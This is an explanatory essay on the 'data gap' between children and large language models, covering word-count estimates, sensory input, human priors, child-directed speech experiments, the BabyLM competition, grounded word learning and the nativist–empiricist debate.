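# Why children learn from so little data, and which of their advantages machines could acquire

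## How much less data does a child need, and what does the comparison count?

By the age of five, when most children can hold a conversation and learn the rules of a new board game, they have usually heard tens of millions of words. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from trillions of words of text. The ratio between these two amounts is called the data gap. Psychologists, linguists and machine-learning researchers study it partly to understand children and partly to find out whether machines could learn from less data.

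The size of the gap depends on what we count. A leading open model of 2026 has received about 700,000 times as many words as a five-year-old, but about as many raw bits as a three-year-old if we include what the child sees. Both calculations are sound, though neither figure alone measures how good a learner the child is.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It reads text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and which average about three quarters of an English word each. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the text is "the cat climbed the", the next word is "tree", and the network gave "tree" a probability of 0.25, its error on that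 token is −log₂ 0.25, or 2 bits. With a probability of 0.5, the error would have been 1 bit. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to the next piece of text. Anything the model learns about grammar, facts or arithmetic at this stage comes from repeating that step over the whole body of text.

Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, distinguish two ways of adapting a model after its initial training. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards, such as conversations that human raters liked. With in-context learning, the user puts a few examples in the prompt, such as three English words with their translations into an invented language, and the model applies the pattern to a fourth word without any change to its weights.

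A pretrained model that meets a new task in this way is no beginner. It has a prior, meaning whatever a learner expects before it sees the data in question, and a prior can come from evolution, from design or from earlier learning. A toy case gives an idea of what one is worth. Let a learner choose among a million possible rules, all equally likely, and let each example eliminate half of the wrong ones. The learner needs about 20 examples, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Another learner, who uses the same method but starts with only 16 candidate rules, needs about four. (If the true rule is not among the 16, the second learner never finds it.)

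Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level on a given task. A figure for it is meaningful only if the task, the prior and the unit of data are stated. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on many millions of miles. The contrast is startling if we count only from the first driving lesson, but by then the teenager has had some sixteen years of practice at seeing, moving around obstacles and guessing what other people are about to do. Language models also seem to need less data when their earlier training is left out. A model shown one page about an unfamiliar programming tool will often use the tool correctly, which counts as learning from one page if we ignore its training, and from one page and trillions of tokens if we include it.

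### Counting words

Nobody has recorded everything a child hears, so the estimates come from samples. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put a soft upper bound of about 1 million words a month on the language that people produce around a child, and a lower figure of about 100,000 for children who grow up with little talk. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, pooled hand-transcribed recordings of 42 children from two earlier studies and found an average of 1,537 words an hour of adult speech to the child. At twelve waking hours a day, that is about 561,000 words a month, which falls between the two earlier figures. Children vary a lot, and one standard deviation either way (multiplying or dividing by 1.71) gives a range of about 330,000 to 960,000.

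DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model released in April 2026 whose weights anyone can download, is a convenient one to compare with a child. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it pretrained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens, or roughly 24 trillion words.

| Age | Words heard: low | Central | High | Data gap: central | Data gap: full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 million | 20 million | 36 million | 1.2 million | 670,000 to 6.7 million |
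| 5 | 6 million | 34 million | 60 million | 710,000 | 400,000 to 4 million |
| 12 | 14 million | 81 million | 144 million | 300,000 | 170,000 to 1.7 million |

The low and high columns use the 2023 bounds, and the central column uses the 2026 rate. All three assume that a child hears the same amount every month. Frank found no significant trend between 8 and 36 months in four sets of recordings, so the rows for ages 5 and 12 are extrapolation, though the last row agrees with Wilcox and colleagues, who put the total for American children at under 100 million words by the start of adolescence. Reading adds to the total later. Frank estimated in 2023 that two or three books a week add 10 million words a year, and that an avid reader might reach 400 million by age 20. DeepSeek's model was trained on 60,000 times as many words as that reader.

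The model's side of the ratio is also uncertain. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion training tokens for another large Chinese open model, and using that figure halves every ratio in the table. The number of words per token also varies with the text. In the transcripts of speech to children that Frank used in 2026, 24 million words made about 47 million tokens, which is closer to half a word per token. If we make every choice that shrinks the gap (the model with fewer training tokens, half a word per token, a talkative household, age 12), the ratio falls to about 54,000.

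A popular version of the comparison, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics in *Brains over Bots* (2025), is that a human who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At the central rate above, that much listening comes to about 620 billion words. Hearing DeepSeek's 24 trillion words would take more than three and a half million years.

The difference between those two figures is a reason to be suspicious of the ratio. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on a dataset of about 500 billion tokens. Measured against the same five-year-old, the ratio has grown 64-fold since then because developers used more text. They did so because text was plentiful and more of it produced better models, which now write software and answer university exam questions, things no five-year-old does. The ratio in the table is therefore the amount of data a developer chose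 to use for one set of skills, divided by the amount a child happens to hear while acquiring another.

Estimates of how much less data a child needs can change completely when children and models are compared on the same task. Wilcox and colleagues report that the best entries in BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on 100 million words or fewer, came within a few percentage points of people on tests of whether a sentence is grammatical. That leaves hardly any gap to explain on that task. The large ratios apply to more flexible reasoning, such as in-context learning. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human-like amounts of language produced incoherent continuations at best and could not learn a new task from a prompt, whereas even a child who hears very little language can learn a new game at school.

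### Counting what a child sees and feels

DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens are text. A child who hears "cup" is often looking at one, or has just dropped it, and some people think the data gap disappears if we also count what the child sees and does.

The essay *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) compares a child's sensory input with the training data of Llama 65B, a Meta model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At 16 bits a token, enough to pick one item from a vocabulary of 65,536, that is 22.4 trillion bits. A three-year-old who is awake for 12 hours a day has lived through about 47 million waking seconds, and would have to take in about 474,000 bits a second to match Llama. By the essay's rough count, hearing supplies 160,000 bits a second and touch 4 million. Vision supplies 26 billion if we treat the eyes as a pair of 576-megapixel cameras.

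The camera figure is much too high, because the retina compresses the image heavily before sending it to the brain. From recordings of guinea-pig retinas, Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye transmits about 10 million bits a second. Even at that rate, a three-year-old has received about 470 trillion bits, counting one eye because the two see nearly the same scene. DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens, at 16 bits each, come to 512 trillion bits. The gap, which was more than a million-fold in words, nearly disappears when measured in bits.

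Much of that visual stream is repetitive. A child sees the same kitchen every morning, and each second looks much like the one before. The essay responds that internet text is also repetitive, and that repetition may even help a learner sort out what matters. That is fair, but researchers have no agreed way to subtract the repetition from either side, and the tie could easily be off by a factor of a hundred.

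Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, has a better objection. He estimates, without having double-checked, that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain from the senses is visual. Yet people who are blind from birth, and even deafblind people, are about as capable as everyone else except at tasks that need the missing sense. If the quantity of sensory data explained human learning, people who lost nearly all of it should learn much less.

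In the case of blind children, this objection seems right to most people who have thought about it, and it seriously weakens the argument from bytes. The deafblind case is less clear because it depends on how one counts touch. At 4 million bits a second, touch would make up over a quarter of the total once vision is reduced to 10 million. The objection also doesn't rule out the more modest idea that it helps to connect words with some experience of the things they refer to, however few bits that takes. Blind children have such experience too, for example from holding a cup.

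Byrnes also says that anyone who counts a child's visual input should count a model's. Many current models have plenty of visual input. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, quotes the developers of Kimi K2.5, the successor to Kimi K2, as saying they trained it further on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens.

The comparison could also count evolution as part of the child's data. There are two ways to do this, and they give very different results. The first adds up the lives of all the ancestors whose survival and death shaped the human brain, over hundreds of millions of years, which nobody knows how to convert into tokens. The second counts only the information that reaches a newborn through the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, worth two bits each, so it fits into 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. DeepSeek's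 training tokens take up 64 terabytes, about 85,000 times as much. The genome is too small to hold that much information, but it could hold a compact bias about what to look for, which would put the child in the position of the learner with 16 candidate rules.

### Taking the prior away from adults

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tried to measure how much prior knowledge helps players by removing it. They built a simple platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and takes it to a door. Nobody told the players any of this. The researchers then redrew the game to make familiar things look unfamiliar, but kept the layout, the rewards and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 online players tried each version.

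| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
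| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues masked together | 20 | 40 |

The players' routes are as informative as their times. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before trying the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. In the fully masked version, players wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many who finished said they had done so only by memorising the route.

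To test whether the masked games were simply harder to make out visually, Dubey and colleagues also gave similar versions of a smaller game to a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves, or which surfaces could bear weight made no significant difference to the agent, which had no prior knowledge of such things. But it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked similar. The researchers attributed this to the design of its network, which treats similar patches of an image alike, so even this agent had a prior built in by engineers.

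So adults owe most of their speed at this game to what they already knew. Even with that knowledge masked, they learned from far fewer actions than a blank-slate program. On an earlier, easier game, people finished in just under a minute with about 3,000 key presses, while the agent took about 4 million actions. At the same pace, the twenty minutes adults spent on the fully masked game comes to roughly 60,000 key presses, less than a sixtieth of what the agent needed on the easier game. The comparison is crude because the games differ, and the dropouts probably make the human average look better than it is. The masked players could also still use much of what they knew. Things fell down, the left arrow moved the figure left, and they knew what a video game is. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game themselves, even after hundreds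 of rounds on an earlier version.

Agents have improved a lot since 2018. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system that learns a model of the game and uses it to plan, beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. Most of the games where it fell far behind require long exploration with few rewards, and prior knowledge, such as what a key is for, helps most in those games.

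Dubey's players were adults, and the experiment cannot show where their priors came from. The researchers noticed that players did worst without the cues that infants acquire first. Babies treat objects as bounded, connected things by about two months, begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise particular objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. The match is suggestive, but it rests on a single game. Priors can also hurt performance. In another small game, which showed a robot and a princess, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the round. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward, because it stumbled on prizes hidden in what looked like empty space.

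People mainly disagree about how much of the human advantage remains once the priors are equal. Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's thirty hours of driving with a machine's whole history. But he argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive in thirty hours even after taking in eighteen years' worth of videos, books and simulated worlds. If one existed, he says, car companies would have used it, because it would be far easier than what they do now. Others reply that such a system may be too big to run on a car's computer. If Byrnes is right, part of the human advantage comes from how people learn, in addition to what they already know.

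### The candidate explanations

In 2023, Frank proposed three explanations, which he stressed are compatible. Evolution may have given infants either "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events or constraints on brain architecture that make such knowledge emerge quickly. Children may also ground language in sensory experience, linking words to what they see, hear, touch and do. Finally, the language they hear may be easier to learn from, since much of it comes in conversations they take part in and adults simplify some of what they say. As tentative support for this last idea, he noted that chatbots probably owe their conversational skill to fine-tuning on human feedback.

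He also warned that part of the gap could be an artefact of the tests, because researchers test models on difficult reasoning problems and children on simple tasks with plenty of support. He doubted that this explained the whole gap, because human adults pass most of the tests that models do, despite having encountered far less language than any of the models.

*Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a constructivist framework that starts from the learner's development, in which children build their language system from experience. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' account of this work, what children do with information matters more than how much they get. They combine signals that arrive together from several senses, and they seek out experience by crawling towards a new toy or pointing at something interesting. Their social,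 cognitive and motor skills also keep growing, so a two-year-old can learn things from a sentence that a one-year-old cannot. Frank (2026) similarly proposed that children get more out of each additional word as they grow older, partly because they use the language they have to learn more of it.

Finally, Zhao, Duan and Cai (2025) argue in *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* that a child's linguistic input should include the words children say to themselves, aloud or silently, and the words replayed during sleep. Nobody knows how many words that would add. If it multiplied a five-year-old's total by ten, the gap in the table would fall from about 700,000 to 70,000.

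## Is there something special in what children hear and see?

Children might need less data because they get better data. Parents use short sentences, repeat themselves and name whatever the child is holding, and very little internet text is like that. This is one of Frank's explanations for the data gap, and the easiest to try on a machine.

To test whether the input matters, researchers train two copies of the same untrained network, one on transcripts of speech to children and the other on an equal number of words from a source such as Wikipedia, then give both the same tests. Psychologists call this controlled rearing, and nobody could do it with real children. If the copy trained on child speech did much better, good input would explain part of the gap. If it did no better, the cause would have to be the learner or something missing from transcripts, such as tone of voice or the objects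 in view.

### Child speech against other text

In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) compared five training sets of about 29 million words each. One was the English part of CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations between children and their caregivers, about 90% of it involving children aged two to five. Another was TinyDialogues, a set of conversations written by GPT-4, each involving an imaginary child aged 2, 5, 10 or 15. The other three were drawn from film and television subtitles, Wikipedia, and the mixed corpus of the BabyLM competition. The researchers trained two kinds of network on each set: GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and RoBERTa, which fills in blanked-out words using the text on both sides.

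They tested grammar with Zorro, a set of sentence pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", built from words common in speech to children. The network passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. For word meaning, they measured the correlation between the network's word similarities and people's ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

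| Training text | GPT-2: grammar | GPT-2: meaning | RoBERTa: grammar | RoBERTa: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |
| Subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |
| CHILDES | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |

Real speech to children came last or nearly last in every column. It did worst on word meaning, even though adults often name objects when they talk to children. Feng and colleagues concluded that the child's advantage comes from a more efficient learning algorithm. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because children get more than a transcript records, and short sentences may suit a learner with a short memory. GPT-2 takes in 1,024 tokens at a time, so short sentences help it little.

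In 2021, however, Huebner and colleagues had found that BabyBERTa, a small network trained on 5 million words of speech to children, matched the grammar scores of a RoBERTa model trained on 30 billion words. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) compared speech to children with Wikipedia in English, French and German, using 2 to 4 million words of each. A small GPT-2 trained on speech to children scored 76% on Zorro, compared with 69% for one trained on Wikipedia. The two tied at 61% on BLiMP, a broader grammar test. On subject–verb agreement, training on Wikipedia gave higher scores in all three languages, by 71% to 60% in English and 80% to 64% in French.

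Some of the Zorro advantage came from items about questions, and questions make up 40% of the English child-directed sentences. Word frequency also distorts these tests, because a network can pass an item just because it has often seen the noun or verb. "Daddy" occurs 7,028 times in the English child transcripts and five times in the Wikipedia sample, while "president" occurs 49 times in the transcripts and 1,473 times in Wikipedia. Padovani and colleagues therefore built new test sentences with a controlled mix of common and rare words from each corpus, and again found no grammatical advantage for child-directed speech.

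Verbs seemed a better place to look for a benefit from speech to children, since earlier work had suggested that such speech lets a learner work out what verbs mean without much grammar. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* by shuffling the words within every training sentence, which destroys most English grammar but keeps the same words together. They then measured how often the networks could tell a sentence with its original verb from one with a mismatched verb. Shuffling lowered accuracy by 13 points, from 92.9%, for the network trained on speech to children. The drop was about 1 point larger for Wikipedia and 3 points larger for books and periodicals. But it was no larger for a network trained mostly on video calls between adult strangers, so the small benefit seems to come from conversation in general.

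There is less evidence from children than the idea's popularity suggests. Padovani and colleagues noted in 2025 that most of it concerns the melody and sound of child-directed speech, and much less concerns grammar or word meaning. Children of the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, hear very little speech addressed to them and learn their language anyway. In studies of English, however, speech addressed to children predicts their vocabulary much better than speech they overhear. A plausible reason is that toddlers pay attention when someone talks to them. This would not help a network that processes every word regardless.

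### One family at a time

Pooled corpora like CHILDES combine speech from hundreds of households, but each child grows up in one. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained networks on individual families' talk, using transcripts from BabyView, a collection of videos from cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months. The 20 English-speaking families supplied between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens each, 2.8 million in total. The researchers trained models on each family separately, on four mixtures of families and on all the families together, using four network designs with five random starting points for each design.

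More data clearly improved GPT-2's grammar. Its average score on Zorro, a grammar test, was 55% when trained on data from a single family and 67% when trained on data from all 20. Its word-similarity score rose from 0.05 to 0.15. On a test of whether a made-up kind of thing inherits the properties of its category, its score rose only from 50.1% to 50.5%, and on everyday knowledge of the physical and social world it stayed at chance.

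With TinyDialogues, scores on all four tests rose steadily as the training text grew from 10 million to 200 million words. To learn everyday knowledge from text, a network therefore seems to need either far more conversation than these recordings contain or conversation about more things. Toddlers don't need to be told that a dropped cup falls, and parents rarely tell them.

The Zorro figures also let us compare the effects of data quality and quantity. Increasing the data 20-fold raised scores by 12 points, or about 9 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, the BabyLM mixture's lead of nearly 5 points over CHILDES equals the gain from roughly three times as much data. This is only a rough estimate, because the two experiments differ in scale and vocabulary. But even if speech to children had instead been three times as informative as other text, a gap of 700,000 would have shrunk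 only to about 230,000.

Models trained on data from families with similar amounts of talk differed in score by several points. To find out why, the researchers computed 175 features of each dataset and looked for those that predicted success. One of the most consistent was how strongly neighbouring words predict each other. Variety in the sequence of word types, such as nouns following verbs or adjectives, and the number of related exchanges between child and adult were also associated with higher scores. Developmental psychologists associate roughly the same features with good input for children. I would be cautious about this list, though, because with 175 features and only 25 overlapping datasets, some will correlate with success by chance. Several of the best predictors, such as the number of words the child says, also partly measure the size of the dataset.

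*Baby Scale* also checked whether the words that were easy for the models were ones that children learn early. They were to some extent, but word frequency predicted children's learning at least as well.

### The BabyLM competition

The BabyLM Challenge limits the amount of training text and lets researchers change everything else. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the text the organisers supplied for the first round. Only 5% of it was speech to children. The largest part, 31%, was film subtitles, partly because the organisers had access to fewer than 10 million words of transcribed child-directed speech at the time.

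| Round | Main change in the rules | Winner on language tasks, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Fixed text, unlimited passes over it | ELC-BERT, in which each layer of the network can draw on all earlier layers |
| 2024 | Entrants may choose their own text; new track with images | GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks |
| 2025 | At most ten passes over the text; new track with a teacher model | A diffusion model, which learns to restore text with many words blanked out |

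The 2023 winner also outscored Llama 2, a Meta model trained on trillions of words, on the competition's tests. The main test of grammar was BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Other tests covered language understanding, and for these entrants could fine-tune their models on labelled examples. Fine-tuning was necessary because models of this size are bad at learning from a prompt. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain that the internal circuits needed for this appear only after a network has processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. BabyLM has therefore made most of its progress on grammar, where the data gap was already small.

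When entrants could choose their own text in 2024, the winners used mostly text unlike what children hear. GPT-BERT's training text was one third BabyLM corpus, one third educational web pages and one third synthetic textbook-style writing, so only about 10% of it was speech to children. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) also reported that scores rose with the amount of computation, so some of the progress came from more computation on the same words. After the organisers limited the number of passes over the text in 2025, scores no longer rose with computation in either text-only track. Progress also slowed. No entry trained on 100 million words beat the previous year's GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained under the new rules. GPT-BERT scored up to 63.0 on the language tasks, compared with 58.4 for the winning entry.

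The gains in all three rounds came mostly from changing the network's design or what it was trained to predict. GPT-BERT's mixed objective may work because blanking a different word on each pass turns one sentence into several training examples. The fourth round, in 2026, added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

### Why starting with simple sentences did not help

Children hear simpler sentences first, and many BabyLM entrants trained their networks in a similar order, a method called curriculum learning. They sorted text by sentence length, by how rare the words were or by how deeply the clauses were nested, and trained from easy to hard. It was the most popular approach in 2025 and among the most popular in 2023. Warstadt and colleagues describe the 2023 attempts as largely unsuccessful, with modest improvements in a few cases.

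CHILDES records each child's age, so Feng and colleagues could test the real developmental order in their 2024 study. They split the transcripts into five blocks by age and trained GPT-2 on each block ten times before moving to the next. Starting with the youngest children was, if anything, slightly worse. The model scored 75.6% on Zorro in that order, 77.6% from oldest to youngest, and 76.9% in random order.

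The order of sentences within a conversation did make a small difference. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the utterances within each CHILDES conversation, the Zorro score fell by about a point for GPT-2 and more than two for RoBERTa, and the word-similarity scores fell too. Utterances in CHILDES average about four words, so they depend on the surrounding lines for much of their meaning.

Nobody knows for certain why the larger-scale ordering failed. One likely reason is that a network trained on shuffled text already learns the easy things first, because common short patterns turn up in every batch and rare complicated ones don't. Sorting the text therefore adds little, and it may do harm because the network can partly forget the early material while it trains on the later. Another is that text that looks simple to a linguist may not be easy for the network. Orderings based on the model's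 own errors or responses have had more effect. The 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track used a related idea, concentrating on the words its model still predicted poorly as training went on. Parents do something similar when they stop pointing out dogs to a child who already knows the word, whereas a fixed ordering can't adjust to what the learner already knows.

### Do the grammar tests measure what children know?

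Nearly all of these comparisons use pairs of sentences, and Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, doubt that such tests support conclusions about children. A person can say that a single sentence sounds wrong, while the network only has to give that sentence a lower probability than the other one in the pair. Defenders of the tests reply that a sentence's probability depends mostly on its meaning, so comparing two sentences with the same meaning is the fairest way to isolate grammar. Bazin and colleagues leave that dispute open and accept the tests for the sake of argument.

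Even on those terms, the best models fall short of people. GPT-BERT trained on 100 million words scores 86% on BLiMP. The human baseline comes from 20 adults who each judged 335 sentence pairs. They scored close to 90% individually and 96% when their judgements were pooled. If the pooled figure is the right standard, the network makes more than three times as many errors as people do. Most five-year-olds, who have heard perhaps 50 million words, already process grammar much as adults do.

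BLiMP also tests mainly constructions that are common in ordinary text, while linguists who study children are more interested in rare ones. To turn "the boy who can swim is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves "is", the verb of the main clause, to the front, although "can" comes first. Examples that would teach this directly make up well under 1% of speech to children, yet children get it right between the ages of about three and five. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, built a test from four such phenomena and trained networks on 10 to 50 million words chosen to resemble a child's input. The networks did better than chance with only 10 million words, but they improved more slowly than children do as the input grew.

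According to Bazin and colleagues, GPT-2 scored 65% on this test after 10 million words and 69% after 50 million, and at every size it was barely above chance on questions like the one about the boy. Networks trained on Wikipedia scored lower, between 49% and 58%. This is one of the better results for child-like text. But speech to children made up less than half of Yang and colleagues' corpus, and much of the rest was subtitles and adult dialogue, so the result fits the earlier finding that the benefit comes from conversation in general.

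Bazin and colleagues also question how realistic the training is. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words trains on a billion words in total, while a child hears most sentences only once. Corpora that researchers call developmentally plausible also vary enormously in how much speech they contain. Both criticisms are fair, and both suggest that BabyLM results understate the gap between children and models.

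Their boldest argument seems weaker to me. They find that the share of child-directed speech makes little consistent difference to networks, and they infer that networks and children must learn in different ways. That would follow if we knew that the share made a large difference to children, but the Tsimane example, which they discuss, is a reason to doubt that it does. They also allow for a simpler explanation, that speech to children contains about as much linguistic information as text for adults. The questions that children master and networks don't are better evidence that the two learn differently.

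### Matching words to a child's view

All the experiments so far left out what the child sees. Vong and colleagues (2024) included some of it in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one boy wore now and then between the ages of 6 and 25 months, which covered about 1% of his waking life. They paired some 600,000 still frames from the video with 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly things adults said to him.

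Their method trains the network only to match frames with utterances. One part of the network converts each frame into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for each utterance, producing a list of the same length. The similarity *s* between two lists is high when they point in the same direction. For a frame *f*, the network assigns each candidate utterance *u* a probability proportional to exp(*s*(*f*, *u*)/τ), where τ is a constant that controls how strongly the probability is concentrated on the closest match. If the boy was looking at a ball when his mother said "shall we roll the ball?", and the network gives that utterance a probability of 0.25 among the candidates, its error is 2 bits, just as in next-word prediction. Training raises the similarity of pairs that occurred together and lowers that of mismatched pairs.

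Any single pair may be misleading, because people often talk about things that are out of sight. But over thousands of pairs, balls are in view more often when someone says "ball" than when someone says "spoon", and that difference is large enough for the network to learn from.

To test it, the researchers gave the network a word and four frames, only one of which showed what the word named. Across 22 categories, it chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 66.7% on the same test. When the researchers shuffled the pairs so that the words no longer matched what the child was seeing, accuracy dropped to 26.7%, which shows that the network had learned from the match between words and images.

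The network had no built-in notion of an object and no rule that a new word probably names a new thing. Many psychologists had thought that a learner would need such aids to get started, and for some nouns this now looks wrong. But the result has limits. The test frames came from the same child's home, and on pictures of objects against a plain background, in 64 categories, the network scored only 34.7%. Its vision part had already trained on the boy's videos before the network received any words, and without that training the main score fell to 38%. People had also transcribed the speech, whereas an infant has to find the words in a stream of sound. The experiment did not measure whether seeing things reduces the amount of language a learner needs, which is what matters for the data gap.

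BabyLM's image track comes closer to measuring that. Entrants can use unlimited images alongside 100 million words, and the organisers supply a dataset in which half of the words are captions or descriptions of 2.9 million pictures. In 2024, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. In 2025, the only entry scored 26.7 on the visual tests, while both baselines scored above 49. The images didn't noticeably help with language either. The better baseline scored 55.8 on the language tasks, while a plain GPT-2 trained on 100 million words without images scored 55.4.

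The trouble may be partly technical. For copyright reasons, the organisers distributed some images only after another network had processed them, and Charpentier and colleagues accept that this may have held entrants back. In a paper for the same workshop, Ganescu and colleagues beat the baselines with a network that adjusts how much it relies on the picture for each word. This makes sense because a picture helps with "dog" but hardly at all with "although". Captioned web photographs are also a poor imitation of a child's experience, since they are well lit and centred on their subject, and nothing in them moves or responds to touch.

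Researchers now have better recordings. The 2025 release of BabyView has about 1,500 hours of video, roughly 25 times what Vong and colleagues used, and the First 1,000 Days project has recorded a few children at home far more densely. So far, more realistic footage has not made learning easier for machines. Long and colleagues, who introduced BabyView in 2024, found that vision networks improved with more of the footage but still did worse than networks trained on curated photographs. A toddler's camera mostly records floors, ceilings and blurred close-ups of toys. Researchers can compare machines' results with children's using DevBench, a set of tasks matched to abilities that emerge at different ages, such as choosing the picture that goes with a word or sentence.

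### What blind children show

Children don't need sight to learn language. The clearest evidence comes from children blind from birth, who become fluent speakers and even learn words for seeing. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl who, at about three, lifted her hands when someone told her to "look up". Sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads back. She evidently took "look" to mean exploring something with her hands, and she kept it distinct from "touch". She must have learned much of this from the sentences in which people used the word, together with what she was doing at the time.

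Sight does seem to speed up early word learning. *The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson, 2024) compared the vocabularies of 40 blind children, two years old on average, with those of more than 6,500 sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind, although they varied a great deal. They said much the same kinds of words as the sighted children, with a similar proportion of concrete words.

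A blind child who at 24 months has the vocabulary of an 18-month-old has needed about a third more speech to get there. That is 3.4 million extra words at Frank's average rate, if people talk to her as much as they do to other children. Even if she also needed a third more speech to reach a five-year-old's level, DeepSeek's model would have trained on more than 500,000 times as many words as she had heard by then. A third more is probably too pessimistic for that age, because the delay is in early vocabulary and blind children go on to become fluent.

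## What are children born expecting, and what is the evidence?

Speech to children turned out to be fairly ordinary training data, and blind children become fluent, so neither the kind of speech children hear nor what they see explains much of the data gap. Evolution may instead have given children better expectations to start from, like those of the learner with only 16 candidate rules.

Nativists think infants are born with specific expectations, for instance that grammatical rules apply to phrases or that hidden objects still exist. Empiricists think infants start with general ways of learning and acquire such expectations from experience. Both sides accept that something is inborn, since a rabbit raised alongside a child never learns English. They disagree about how much is inborn and whether any of it is specific to one subject, such as language.

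### The poverty of the stimulus

Noam Chomsky argued that children know more about their language than they could work out from what they hear, so biology must supply the rest. He called this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and his standard example is the yes-or-no question.

A child who hears "the boy is happy" and "is the boy happy?" could conclude that a question moves the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "is" or "can") to the front. She could also conclude that it moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules work for short sentences. For "the boy who can swim is happy", the first rule gives "can the boy who swim is happy?", which no English speaker says. Yang and colleagues set out the argument in steps, which for this example go roughly as follows:

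1. The child has to find the rule that adults use among all the rules she might consider.
2. Nearly everything she hears fits several of them, and parents rarely correct grammar.
3. Children reliably find the right rule anyway.
4. A general-purpose learner would have no reason to prefer that rule to the others.
5. Children must therefore have an inborn bias, specific to language, towards rules about phrases.

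The evidence for step 3 is good but not perfect. In 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had children aged three to five ask a Jabba the Hutt doll questions. The children made many mistakes, such as saying "is" twice, but never the one that the first-auxiliary rule predicts. In 2008, Ben Ambridge and colleagues found that children do occasionally make that mistake.

Critics have mostly attacked step 2. Pullum and Scholz (2002) examined four cases that linguists had used to support the argument and concluded that all four failed. Some of their examples of the supposedly missing sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal*, so those examples don't show that toddlers hear such sentences. But Geoffrey Sampson, using a corpus of speech, estimated that even three-year-olds who hear little talk hear a relevant sentence about every other day.

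Legate and Yang (2002) replied that the child has to rule out every wrong rule that fits the simple questions, not just the first-auxiliary rule, and that there are in principle infinitely many. This is a fair point, but it applies to all learning, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules. Every learner therefore needs some bias. The argument shows that children have one, but further evidence is needed to show that it is specific to language.

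### Learning grammar from use

Michael Tomasello, a developmental psychologist, thinks children can learn grammar without an innate bias about it. In his usage-based account, they first learn whole phrases and simple frames, such as "where's the ___?", and gradually notice what the frames have in common. They do this with abilities they also use outside language, mainly finding patterns and working out what other people mean.

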